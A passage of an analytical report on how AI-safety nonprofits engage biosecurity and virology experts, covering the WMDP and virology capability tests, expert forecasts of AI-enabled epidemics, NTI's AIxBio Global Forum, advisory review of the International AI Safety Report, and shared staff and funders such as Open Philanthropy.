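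This procedure gave WMDP's question writers less freedom than the virologists had a year later. The virologists could write about anything that had gone wrong in their own laboratories, as long as it involved methods SecureBio wanted to cover. WMDP's writers worked from a theory of how harm happens, and if that theory was wrong, even good questions would measure the wrong thing. WMDP was the only one of these projects that needed chemists.

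CAIS wanted to use WMDP to remove knowledge from AI models as well as to measure it. In unlearning, researchers alter a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The experts' questions in effect specified which knowledge to remove, so researchers could count a lower WMDP score as a success if the model's scores on general tests stayed about the same.

WMDP is now mainly of historical interest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on it, compared with 60% for human experts, but they acknowledge that the test focuses on theory. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model could help someone do laboratory work. They present the virology test as addressing this gap, although it also measures advice about laboratory work rather than the work itself.

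### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for probabilities instead of test questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute studies forecasting in general, including forecasts of nuclear risk, so it is not an AI-safety nonprofit by its stated purpose. But GovAI also publishes the study, and two of the study's authors, Donoughe and Jon Sanders, had worked on the Virology Capabilities Test.

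The panel had considerable practical knowledge. According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts report expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% have a doctorate. The institute recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, biosecurity think tanks and major workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops presumably take the subject more seriously than most biologists do, so the panel's opinions may not represent the profession's.

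Each participant estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, and then estimated it again under thirteen hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

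The two numbers also indicate how likely the experts thought the advance was. Let *E* be the epidemic and *C* the event that AI matches the top team. For anyone with consistent beliefs, P(*E*) is at least P(*E* | *C*) × P(*C*). If P(*E*) is 0.3% and P(*E* | *C*) is 1.5%, then P(*C*) can be at most 20%. Group medians need not obey this rule, because they may come from different people, but they fit the panel's direct answers, in which most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030.

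The institute and SecureBio then measured how well virologists do as a group and found that o3 could already match the top performers in April 2025. A panel of well-qualified people had therefore misjudged the pace of AI by at least five years. The group test also supplied part of what the original baseline lacked, because virologists working together can pool their knowledge as they would in a laboratory.

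When the experts imagined a model that good by early 2026, many would also have imagined AI progressing faster in other ways. Their higher estimates probably reflected both, so we can't conclude that the annual risk had risen to 1.5%. A later survey suggests that reaching the threshold changed opinions less than the conditional forecast implied. Some months after o3 reached it, Parry and colleagues asked a panel of 77 about a similar outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median was still 0.3%. Parry and colleagues do not report how many of the panel knew about o3's result, and the difference could be partly because some did not.

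In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The first measure included keeping the most capable models proprietary. The open-weight models that Reflection AI tested in 2026 show that this condition has not been met for virology knowledge, so the 0.4% figure assumes a policy that governments have yet to adopt.

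### How well virologists predicted a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues' panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its main task was to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before they were known. The experts' predictions could then be checked directly against the results, which is rarely possible with forecasts of epidemics.

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate. Their median prediction was that 30% of novices would complete the three core tasks with only the internet, and 40% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts' predictions were in between. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the groups' ranking stayed the same in more than three quarters of the simulations that Parry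 and colleagues ran to test it. The virologists may have overestimated novices because, after years of doing these procedures, they had forgotten how hard they were to learn.

The virologists' mistake is a reason to give their forecasts less weight than their answers to technical questions. They are still the right people to ask whether an answer about a failed experiment is correct, because they can draw on experience. Predicting how beginners will cope, or how often an epidemic will occur, requires skills that virologists do not learn in the laboratory. An AI-safety group overstates its support if it cites their forecasts as equally authoritative.

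### How much say the contributors had

In each project, the organisation that recruited the experts also set the research question. The virologists had the most freedom, because they chose which problems from their own work to submit, but they could not decide whether a test was a good way to measure the danger.

It is unclear whether the experts could have objected publicly. SecureBio's account doesn't name any of its 68 contributors, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes its experts only by background. Neither mentions a fee. WMDP's budget suggests that at least some of its writers were paid, but *The WMDP Benchmark* does not break down the sum. Some scientists may prefer anonymity when a project concerns weapons, but it makes public disagreement harder, because a contributor who disagrees with the conclusion must first reveal that he or she took part.

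Reviewers of the virology test could challenge a question, and the authors could then correct it or drop it, so the published test contains only questions that a few experts could agree on. A survey, by contrast, can record disagreement. The middle half of the estimates in Parry and colleagues' first round ran from 0.005% to 1%. That 200-fold range is more informative than the median of 0.3%, which readers are likely to remember.

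Three months later, 65 of the 77 experts in that survey returned, saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and could revise their own. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. This is a better arrangement than most contributors get, although Parry and colleagues still chose the questions and wrote the conclusions.

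After the test, SecureBio also asked some of its virologists whether an AI model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, though none was using such models at work. In its account, SecureBio doesn't mention asking them whether the results showed a danger or what AI companies should do. AI developers received the results months before publication, according to Chow's article in *TIME*, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

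SecureBio has developed several more tests and revised the original, and Mueller and Donoughe list expert baselining among the services it has provided to AI developers. It must therefore need specialists regularly, but it is unclear whether it goes back to the same people. SecureBio can keep licensing the questions in a finished test long after losing touch with the virologists who wrote them.

### Who drew the conclusions

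The two main partners in the virology test drew conclusions of very different strength. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reason that the risk depends on how many people have the necessary skills, how many of those people intend harm, and how severe an attack would be. Until now, a few hundred virologists from leading programmes have had these skills. If AI gives those skills to hundreds of millions of people, some will probably want to misuse them.

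This argument depends on whether access to a good adviser gives a person the adviser's skill. If it does, even a tiny share of malicious users could be very dangerous. But the virology test measured only the advice, and the laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to novices. That trial is weak evidence about people who already have some training, who may benefit much more from good advice. Multiplying by hundreds of millions is therefore unjustified, though the weaker claim that AI removes some obstacles for some people is quite plausible.

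SecureBio cautions that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, since it covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial purposes. It partly accepts the objection that only someone with a fair amount of expertise could ask such detailed questions, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing expert help. Epoch AI has also questioned the link between test scores and real danger.

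Both organisations nevertheless recommend restricting access. SecureBio wants public models to withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while letting legitimate researchers obtain it. Hendrycks and Hiscott want companies to filter such guidance by default and to check users before removing the filters. They also want companies to restrict AI agents that can carry out expert virology work, and remote-controlled laboratories to screen for dangerous sequences. Contributing questions did not commit the experts to these recommendations, though some may agree with all of them.

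The contributors' work has had an influence. Mueller and Donoughe report that the virology test came up throughout a US House of Representatives hearing on AI and biology, and that all the leading AI developers have cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents. Accounts of the paper's effect on xAI differ. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter claims that xAI added safeguards as a result of the paper, but Chow found only that xAI had acknowledged the paper and said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards.

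### What virologists said in public

Most of the public comment came from people who had worked on the test or specialise in biosecurity policy. Donoughe told Chow that the results made him "a little nervous", because a lack of expertise had been a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. Hendrycks said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months.

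Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was not involved in the study that Chow mentions. He expected that many more people, with much less training, would become able to manipulate viruses, and he wanted governments to require tests of new models before release. He also thought that AI could speed up work on vaccines and help scientists in countries that lack specialists. His support is significant because his policy centre has worked on epidemics for decades, but he is not a working virologist.

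Chow quotes no virologist from outside the project. The trained virologist who wrote SecureBio's account found the results both impressive and familiar, since the models were doing what experienced colleagues do for one another. The closest thing to a reaction from laboratory scientists is the contributors' enthusiasm about productivity, which concerns the benefits. SecureBio chose the question they were answering and summarised their answers for the public.

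## Advisory panels, expert forums and conferences

Advisers can comment on the conclusions that other people draw from test results, which experts who write the questions seldom get to do. Organisations differ greatly in how far they are required to consider those comments.

### Four grades of advice

Advice comes in at least four grades, depending on what the expert can do when the organisation disagrees.

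The weakest advisory tie is a name on a website or in acknowledgements, which shows only that there was some contact. A paid reviewer comments on a particular piece of work, usually in private, and the organisation can ignore the comments. A standing panel meets repeatedly, and if it publishes statements or papers in its own name, outsiders can compare its advice with what happened afterwards. An approving body can stop a publication or a release. That is more than advice, but it belongs on the same scale because organisations often call such a body an advisory board.

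| Grade | Nearest example | Does an AI-safety nonprofit run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name on a list | The 33 people whom GovAI thanks in its study of AI and bioterrorism | Yes, if GovAI counts as one |
| Paid reviewer | The experts who checked questions for the Virology Capabilities Test, though it is unclear whether they received a fee | Partly: CAIS was one of the two main partners |
| Standing panel that publishes | NTI's AIxBio Global Forum | No, but Concordia AI helps to run one of its groups |
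| Approving body | The board that authorised publication of the laboratory trial with 153 novices | No, though a METR employee helped design the trial |

AI-safety nonprofits clearly have advisers of the two weaker grades, and some of their staff sit on panels run by other organisations. There is no sign that any of these nonprofits needs a biologist's approval before it publishes. One could have such an arrangement privately, but it would have good reason to announce it, because giving outside experts a veto would make its claims more credible.

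The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* describes one of biosecurity's older panels, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers formed in 2014. After a public meeting on AI and biological threats on 4 June 2026, the commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence programme. An AI-safety group could take its questions to a panel like this instead of founding one, though former policymakers probably know more about government than about laboratories.

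### The AIxBio Global Forum

"AIxBio" is shorthand for the overlap between AI and the life sciences. The Forum first met online on 10 and 11 April 2024, when NTI brought together more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers to discuss what the Forum should do. Participants included staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and experts from Britain, China, India, Nigeria and the United States.

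NTI planned a second meeting for early June. Teran, writing for NTI, reports that more than fifty experts met online that autumn in two working groups, one on software for designing biological molecules and the other on assessing risk. The design group discussed how such software could record information about its users' intentions, which would help DNA sellers judge suspicious orders. One participant thought the risk group's strength was its knowledge of fields adjacent to AI, such as screening DNA orders and automating laboratories. The full Forum scheduled another meeting for December 2024, but it is unclear how often it has met since. It has continued to produce papers, including two surveys of new developments in 2026.

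NTI puts the membership at more than 25 and names the 19 people who wanted to make their participation public. One of the 19, Brian Tse, is a full member and works for the AI-safety nonprofit Concordia AI. Another, Conor Griffin, works for Google DeepMind. Most of the others work on biosecurity, disease or biotechnology, at organisations ranging from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience to an African centre for the genomics of infectious diseases. The unnamed members, of whom there are at least seven, may include more AI-safety staff.

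Weiwen Zhang, of Tianjin University's biosafety centre, is also a member. Concordia AI has worked directly with that centre, so their shared membership is not evidence of a new relationship.

### What the Forum's statement asks for

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Forum issued in 2025, warns that AI could make it easier for a malicious person to build a dangerous biological agent, allow the design of pathogens worse than any in nature, and weaken defences such as the screening of DNA orders. The statement focuses particularly on AI agents that carry out several steps of research by themselves and are beginning to operate laboratory equipment. It suggests that, without sufficient guardrails, designing more dangerous pathogens could become feasible within a few years.

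Its request is much less specific than its warnings. It calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to jointly develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches." People who oppose all new AI regulation and people who want a lot of it could both consistently sign this.

The specific requests are in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, and the signatories did not put their names to them. NTI wants governments and private donors to pay for guardrails on biological AI tools, and organisations that fund the life sciences to consider biosecurity when they award money. It also wants governments to spread good practices, as they emerge, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

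The statement has 43 signatories. Three are clearly from AI-safety organisations: Tse, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS and Siméon Campos of SaferAI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a fourth if LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is counted. The list also includes Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and well-known laboratory scientists such as George Church of Harvard and David Relman of Stanford. Signing the statement doesn't mean they agree on other matters, such as the virologists' dispute over risky pathogen research.

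Neither Hendrycks nor Campos appears among the Forum's named members, so CAIS's only visible tie to the Forum is a signature. This is a weak tie, because a signatory agrees with a finished text and need not have advised anyone. The agreement is also personal, since NTI notes that affiliations do not imply institutional endorsement.

Thirteen of the 19 named members signed. Griffin and RAND's Sella Nevo were among the six who did not. A missing signature could equally reflect dissent or an employer's rules about public statements.

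### A group for people who test AI models

In 2026 Concordia AI and NTI launched a Forum working group on evaluating the biological abilities of AI systems, with technical input from SecureBio. As one of the two conveners, Concordia AI, an AI-safety nonprofit, can help decide which questions the group takes up. Judged by who sets the questions, this is the deepest tie in the Forum, much deeper than Tse's membership alone.

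The working group described in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) will not certify tests, endorse a company's safety framework or decide whether a company should release a model. Participants attend by invitation and may discuss only public information. NTI does not publish their names, and nobody may attribute remarks to them. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to talk, but they also prevent outsiders from learning how many participants are biologists or who disagreed.

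The group holds that no evaluation directly measures biological risk. It also wants evaluators to report details that can change a score even when the model stays the same, such as whether they set its reasoning effort to "high" or "max". It plans a common template for these reports.

In one planned exercise, every participant will consider the same finding and decide what it implies for safeguards, deployment and release. The organisers want to learn whether participants disagree because they read the evidence differently, imagine different attackers, or work for organisations that accept different levels of risk. The exercise should reveal these differences, which joint statements tend to hide, although its written summary will not identify anyone.

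All participants come from organisations that develop or run biological tests of AI. The group is therefore useful for connecting people who already work on both biology and AI, but a virologist who has never tested an AI model would probably not qualify.

### Whether the Forum could outlast NTI's support

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) proposed that the Forum become an independent body with its own staff within two to three years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2027. Philanthropies or governments might pay for it. NTI presented this plan at a meeting where experts made recommendations about how to run the Forum.

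NTI considered three long-term arrangements for the Forum: joining a United Nations agency, remaining independent, or becoming part of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil-society groups. A UN agency would have more authority with governments, but NTI's model for one, the International Civil Aviation Organization, takes about two years to develop a standard. NTI also doubted that states would agree to create a new agency for AI. It therefore considered independence the most feasible choice for the foreseeable future.

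In 2026 NTI was still convening the Forum's groups. NTI has launched a separate organisation before, IBBIS, but for now the Forum would probably struggle without NTI's staff.

### Biosecurity specialists and the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat. Several AI-safety nonprofits have staff on the writing team, though the report does not belong to any of them.

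*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 people in its writing group, who work under lead writers and chapter leads. At least two have a background in AI and biosecurity. Richard Moulange of CLTR is a contributor on AI-enabled biological risk, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that interviewed him. Nicole Wheeler, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a member of NTI's Forum. The contributor list does not assign sections to individual writers, so it is unclear how much of the biological and chemical section either wrote.

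Moulange, whose doctorate is in machine learning, also managed research for ERA:AI, a fellowship programme, according to FAS's *Richard Moulange*. He is well placed to explain each field to the other, but he is not an example of the AI-safety community reaching a bench virologist. The writing group also includes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI leads a chapter. AI-safety staff and biosecurity specialists therefore work on the same publication, but the review is long and they may have written about different subjects.

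Biosecurity specialists also reviewed the text. Two of the 71 informal reviewers, Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting, belong to SecureBio. Both had contributed to the laboratory trial with 153 novices, as had another reviewer, Luca Righetti of METR. The same few people therefore took part in projects that look independent of one another. The organisations that reviewed the draft include CLTR and RAND, but not NTI, the Johns Hopkins centre or the OPCW, which has its own scientific advisers.

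None of the reviewers could block publication. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil-society groups and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Even the panel gave only technical feedback. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility. A biosecurity specialist could therefore influence the text much more by joining the writers than by reviewing drafts.

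The section on biological and chemical risks is fairly cautious. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI may give substantially more help with weapons than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. They note continuing disagreement about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts, and acknowledge that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. They recommend no particular policy, but discuss measures unrelated to AI models, including better protection against the spread of disease indoors and antivirals that work against many viruses. The biosecurity specialists probably contributed to this breadth, although the published text does not show who suggested what.

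The publication carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of the chair. Contributors can therefore disagree with it publicly without embarrassment, and it would be wrong to cite Moulange or Donoughe as supporting a conclusion merely because their names appear at the front.

### Biosecurity specialists at AI summits

Conferences bring together more people than panels do, but require less of them. At the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, much of the discussion of severe risks took place at side events. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that AI safety was one of five tracks, but that the safety panels disappeared from the official programme at the last minute. A discussion of Bengio's earlier review of the science also moved to a side event.

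The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and Pour Demain, a European think tank, hosted a two-hour side event about AI and the life sciences on 11 February. The programme page, ENS-PSL's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), lists nine speakers. The table sorts them by the organisation most relevant to their part in the event.

| Type of organisation | Speakers | Number |
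|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero (Johns Hopkins), Sophie Peresson (IBBIS) | 3 |
| Government or EU institution | Catherine Régis (Canada's AI safety institute), Brando Benifei (European Parliament), Friederike Grosse-Holz (EU AI Office) | 3 |
| AI-safety nonprofit | Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) | 1 |
| AI industry body | Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum) | 1 |
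| General policy institute | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment) | 1 |

The programme lists Peresson's affiliation as Sciences Po, the French university, but IBBIS's account, which the reference site Longterm Wiki reproduces, says she leads its international standards project. A count based on the programme would therefore miss one of the three biosecurity specialists. According to IBBIS, Inglesby moderated a discussion on preventing AI from contributing to severe biological harm, and IBBIS spoke about the lack of common international standards for screening DNA orders.

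A leading AI-safety figure and senior biosecurity specialists appeared on the same programme, but this does not show that the event led to further work. None of the nine represented a virology laboratory.

NTI and RAND held a side event at the summit. NTI invited policymakers, AI developers, biosecurity experts and government AI safety institutes. They discussed which AI capabilities would create an unacceptable biological risk, and whether the government institutes might take part in NTI's Forum. NTI's account does not mention AI-safety nonprofits. Some may have attended, but NTI evidently cared more about reaching governments and companies, which can act on its advice directly.

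A speaker's biosecurity affiliation at an AI event can also be misleading. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins centre appeared at a health side event in Paris, but her panel was about trust, transparency and ethics in healthcare (Health Data Hub, 2025), so her appearance is not evidence of a tie concerning biological weapons.

Many AI-safety meetings cover topics on which a virologist would have little to add. For example, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. These are mainly questions for computer scientists, so the absence of biologists from such work does not show whether AI-safety groups consult them on biology.

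### Meetings on biology and health

On 7 May 2026, RAND and the American organisation Helena brought together 15 people in Washington to turn ideas from a January workshop into practical plans. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* lists only policy fields as their expertise: biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign policy. RAND evidently chose the participants for their knowledge of government, though some may have trained as scientists. Because the second workshop built on the first, it is a stronger tie than a single panel discussion.

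The National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that a broader workshop on 11 and 12 August brought together experts from medicine, biotechnology, public health, AI, biosecurity, government and industry. Topics included AI systems that design viruses. An established medical institution had invited AI specialists to discuss biology, so the contact did not depend on AI-safety groups seeking out biologists.

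These 2026 announcements give the speakers' fields of expertise but not their names, so they cannot be used for a count like the one for Paris. An "AI expert" could be from an AI-safety nonprofit, a company or a university computer science department.

AI-safety staff at scientists' own conferences are also harder to document than biosecurity specialists at AI events. SecureBio recruited contributors at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, but recruiting is different from presenting work. Tse spoke when NTI presented the Forum's statement in Geneva, according to NTI's *A Call to Action*, but that was a diplomatic meeting. A proper comparison would check the programmes of virology, biosafety, synthetic-biology and global health security conferences speaker by speaker, and separate talks from posters and recruitment stands. Talks would be the best evidence, because organisers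 usually have to judge that a speaker has something to offer their members.

### Advisers on both sides

SecureBio is a difficult case because it advises or works for organisations with different interests. It provides technical input to the evaluation group that Concordia AI helps run. It has also reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls this the first external review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Under its EU contract, SecureBio will also work in a consortium led by FAR.AI to help the European Commission monitor how AI might expand access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

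This arrangement is defensible because few organisations understand both virology and AI testing, and a rule against working for more than one side would leave some of their clients without competent advice. A reviewer who has seen a company's unredacted evidence should also be better informed than one who has read only the public version.

SecureBio also licenses tests to AI developers, so it has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews. Its knowledge from one client may also be of limited use to another. The evaluation group's rules forbid participants to disclose confidential information, so SecureBio cannot share anything in Anthropic's report that Anthropic has kept private. Its work for Anthropic may improve its judgement, but the other members have to take that judgement partly on trust.

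SecureBio's ties to Concordia AI and to Anthropic involve different work, so it makes sense to count them separately. But if the evaluation group and the review of Anthropic's report reached the same conclusion, those would not be two independent opinions. SecureBio published its review under its own name, which helps because other specialists can examine the reasoning.

A count of a nonprofit's advisers can show how many ties it has to experts, but it is not a reliable measure of their support, because advisers can publicly disagree with the nonprofit. For example, a virologist on the list might tell a newspaper that the nonprofit exaggerates the danger. She would still be an adviser, and her criticism would be good evidence that she is free to dissent, but counting her as a supporter would get her opinion backwards.

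Most of the arrangements above would keep such a disagreement private. Reviewers' comments on the International AI Safety Report do not appear beside the final text, the evaluation group does not attribute remarks, and a joint statement lists only the people who signed it. The nonprofit could solve much of this problem by publishing its advisers' objections, with their permission, and its replies.

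## Shared staff and shared funders

A staff tie exists when one person works in both fields, either at the same time or one after the other. It is usually stronger than a funder tie, which requires only a common donor, because the person brings knowledge and contacts from one job to the other. A funder tie can mean little. For example, one page of Open Philanthropy's database lists 25 grants, nearly all for biosecurity, to 21 organisations. Each pair of these organisations has a funder tie, which makes 210 ties. One of them links the University of Pretoria, which received money to study a kind of ultraviolet light, to Synonym Bio, which received $30,000 for research on food production.

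A donor can also create cooperation that appears to come from shared interests, by paying for a joint project, the meeting where the partners first talk, or the salary of someone who moves between them. The same page lists $43,484 for a 2024 retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention at Wilton Park, a British conference venue, and $7,500 for a biosecurity networking event by Effective Altruism UK. If two guests at such an event later wrote a paper together, an outsider would think the two communities had connected on their own, and would not see the donor's role or the risk that contact would lapse once the donor lost interest.

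However, a shared funder doesn't reliably lead to joint work. Open Philanthropy supported both CAIS and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2023, but the clearest known contact between them is an NTI statement that Dan Hendrycks and Tom Inglesby both signed.

### People who have worked on both sides

Jaime Yassif was the biosecurity programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a funder of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), before she joined NTI. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* names her as the investigator of a $6 million grant to NTI in October 2017. According to Open Philanthropy, she met NTI's leaders several times and commented on their proposed budget and project plans. NTI later announced a further $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and in the same notice welcomed Yassif as a senior fellow who would carry out the projects it paid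 for, including work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. She later became the vice president in charge of NTI's biological programme.

NTI was open about hiring Yassif to run projects funded by a grant from Open Philanthropy, her former employer. She had compared biosecurity groups for a living, so she was an obvious person for one of them to hire. But the staff tie and the funder tie are not separate evidence, since the grant paid for her projects. Both ties also connect a biosecurity group to a grant-maker rather than to an AI-safety nonprofit. Open Philanthropy funds AI safety too, but Yassif worked on biosecurity there.

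Piers Millett, the director of IBBIS, trained as a microbiologist and worked for the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade, becoming deputy head of its support unit, according to NTI's biography of him. His doctorate is in international relations. He also ran the responsibility programme at iGEM, a competition in which students engineer organisms, where he dealt with more than 300 projects by over 4,000 young scientists. When NTI appointed him, he was also a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied catastrophic risks, including those from AI. That fellowship is the only part of his career close to AI safety, and the institute was part of a university, not an AI-safety nonprofit. He is best described as a biosecurity specialist recruited by researchers who study extreme risks.

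David Manheim has moved back and forth between AI safety and biosecurity. According to Foresight Institute's *David Manheim*, he completed a doctorate in public policy at RAND, where he worked on subjects including infectious disease, flood insurance and terrorist finance. Open Philanthropy contracted with him for $65,308 to assess whether infectious disease could threaten humanity's existence, and he planned to interview experts at bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control for the project. He now works for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli group. It focuses mainly on AI policy and standards, with biosecurity a smaller part of its work, according to ALTER (2026). Through ALTER he has also consulted for RAND on biological risk and its overlap with AI.

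ALTER has worked on how Israel might eventually join the Biological Weapons Convention, a question that would normally belong to a foreign ministry. It is a small group with no standing on disease and few of a ministry's advantages, so it evidently has to find contacts where it can. In its account of 2024, ALTER says that a side project to have Israel iodise its table salt gave it access to lawmakers it would not otherwise have met.

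Allison Berke holds a senior engineering post at RAND's Center for AI, Security, and Technology that covers both biosecurity and the security of AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Allison Berke*. She also directs the programme on biological and chemical weapons at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, and she has a doctorate in bioengineering. Because she holds both posts at once, the tie between the two programmes is current. It links AI security research with arms control, but it doesn't link an AI-safety nonprofit to either, because RAND is a policy institute.

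The two most recent leaders of SecureBio's AI team both trained as laboratory scientists. Seth Donoughe studied dragonfly wings and sea anemones as an undergraduate and then worked on the genetics of fruit-fly development, according to Extavour Lab's *Seth Donoughe*, before earning a Harvard doctorate in organismic and evolutionary biology. He joined SecureBio with plenty of laboratory experience, though not with viruses. His successor, Jasper Götting, has a doctorate in virology from Hannover Medical School and previously worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light at Convergent Research, an American nonprofit. Donoughe writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that he chose to leave because "complementary work needs doing". Götting had led the team's research since 2024, so SecureBio presumably lost little of its knowledge of virology in the handover.

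Even Götting's move may be connected to a shared funder. Open Philanthropy gave Convergent Research $400,000 for biosecurity projects and has supported SecureBio for years. Its grants list does not show whether any of the $400,000 paid for his post. He may simply have changed jobs within a small field where one donor funds many of the employers.

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, by contrast, entered the overlap from the computational side.

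### Which way people move

Most of these moves were from biology, public health policy or treaty work into AI or extreme risks in general. None of these people has gone from an AI-safety nonprofit to a laboratory or a foreign ministry.

This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample consists of people whom organisations in the overlap employ or recently employed. Anyone who left an AI-safety group for a virology laboratory would probably appear on the laboratory's website with no mention of AI. A fair test would start with everyone who worked at, say, CAIS or METR five years ago and trace where they went. The Extavour Lab's page provides this kind of record for a former student, whose current position it lists as SecureBio.

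Few of these scientists are likely to return to laboratory work. Universities usually hire laboratory scientists on recent publications, and someone who has spent four years writing tests for AI models has a gap in their publication record. Bench skills also fade. Staff ties of this kind therefore weaken even when nobody resigns, because a virologist's knowledge of laboratory practice dates from when they joined the nonprofit.

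Biosecurity groups, by contrast, exchange staff with governments. Elizabeth Cameron joined NTI in 2017 after serving on the White House National Security Council staff, and Open Philanthropy credits the Johns Hopkins centre with training people who went on to other roles, particularly in the US government. An official who once worked at the centre knows whom to ask about an epidemic. AI-safety groups would need similar former colleagues in health and foreign ministries before they could count on being consulted in the same way.

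### Fellowships

Fellowships are a cheaper way to create staff ties because the fellow need not stay. Johns Hopkins runs the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, which received part of a $19.9 million grant in September 2019, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and works closely with Open Philanthropy. Patrick Boyle, a 2014 fellow, later worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo and contributed to two US National Academies studies, including one on biodefence and synthetic biology. The fellowship therefore reaches people who do or manage biological work. However, it trains them in biosecurity, and Boyle's fellowship came well before AI models could help much in a laboratory.

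On the AI side, MATS is a fellowship programme in which established researchers supervise newcomers to AI safety. MATS lists Seth Donoughe as a mentor on its page about him. It also lists a SecureBio stream under Götting, on evaluating what AI models can do and are inclined to do. Fellows can learn from a trained virologist which biological questions matter, but they will not learn to grow a virus.

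Open Philanthropy has also funded the biosecurity fellowships of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, giving $141,222 for the 2024 fellowship and later $6.53 million for fellowships, policy work and general operations. In September 2023 it gave $286,000 to a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland. These programmes increase the number of people who can advise ministers or test AI models, but do little to bring AI-safety staff into laboratories.

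Coefficient Giving wants more ties between these communities. Its *Request for Proposals*, a call for biosecurity projects that closed in May 2026, suggests a university fellowship to bring computational biologists into biosecurity, and a side event or happy hour at a major microbiology conference. It also directs individuals to a separate fund for people changing careers. If these ideas succeed, the number of ties will rise, and a 2028 survey of them would partly measure the effect of what one donor chose to fund in 2026.

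### Grants by one donor

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It reported that it had directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The table totals its known grants to six organisations relevant to the ties between AI safety and biosecurity.

| Recipient | Known grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16m (2017), $19.9m (September 2019), $10m (2023) | $45.9m |
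| NTI's biological programme | $6m (October 2017), $1.9m (late 2018), $8m (February 2020), $0.5m (May 2020), $1.25m (December 2021) | $17.7m |
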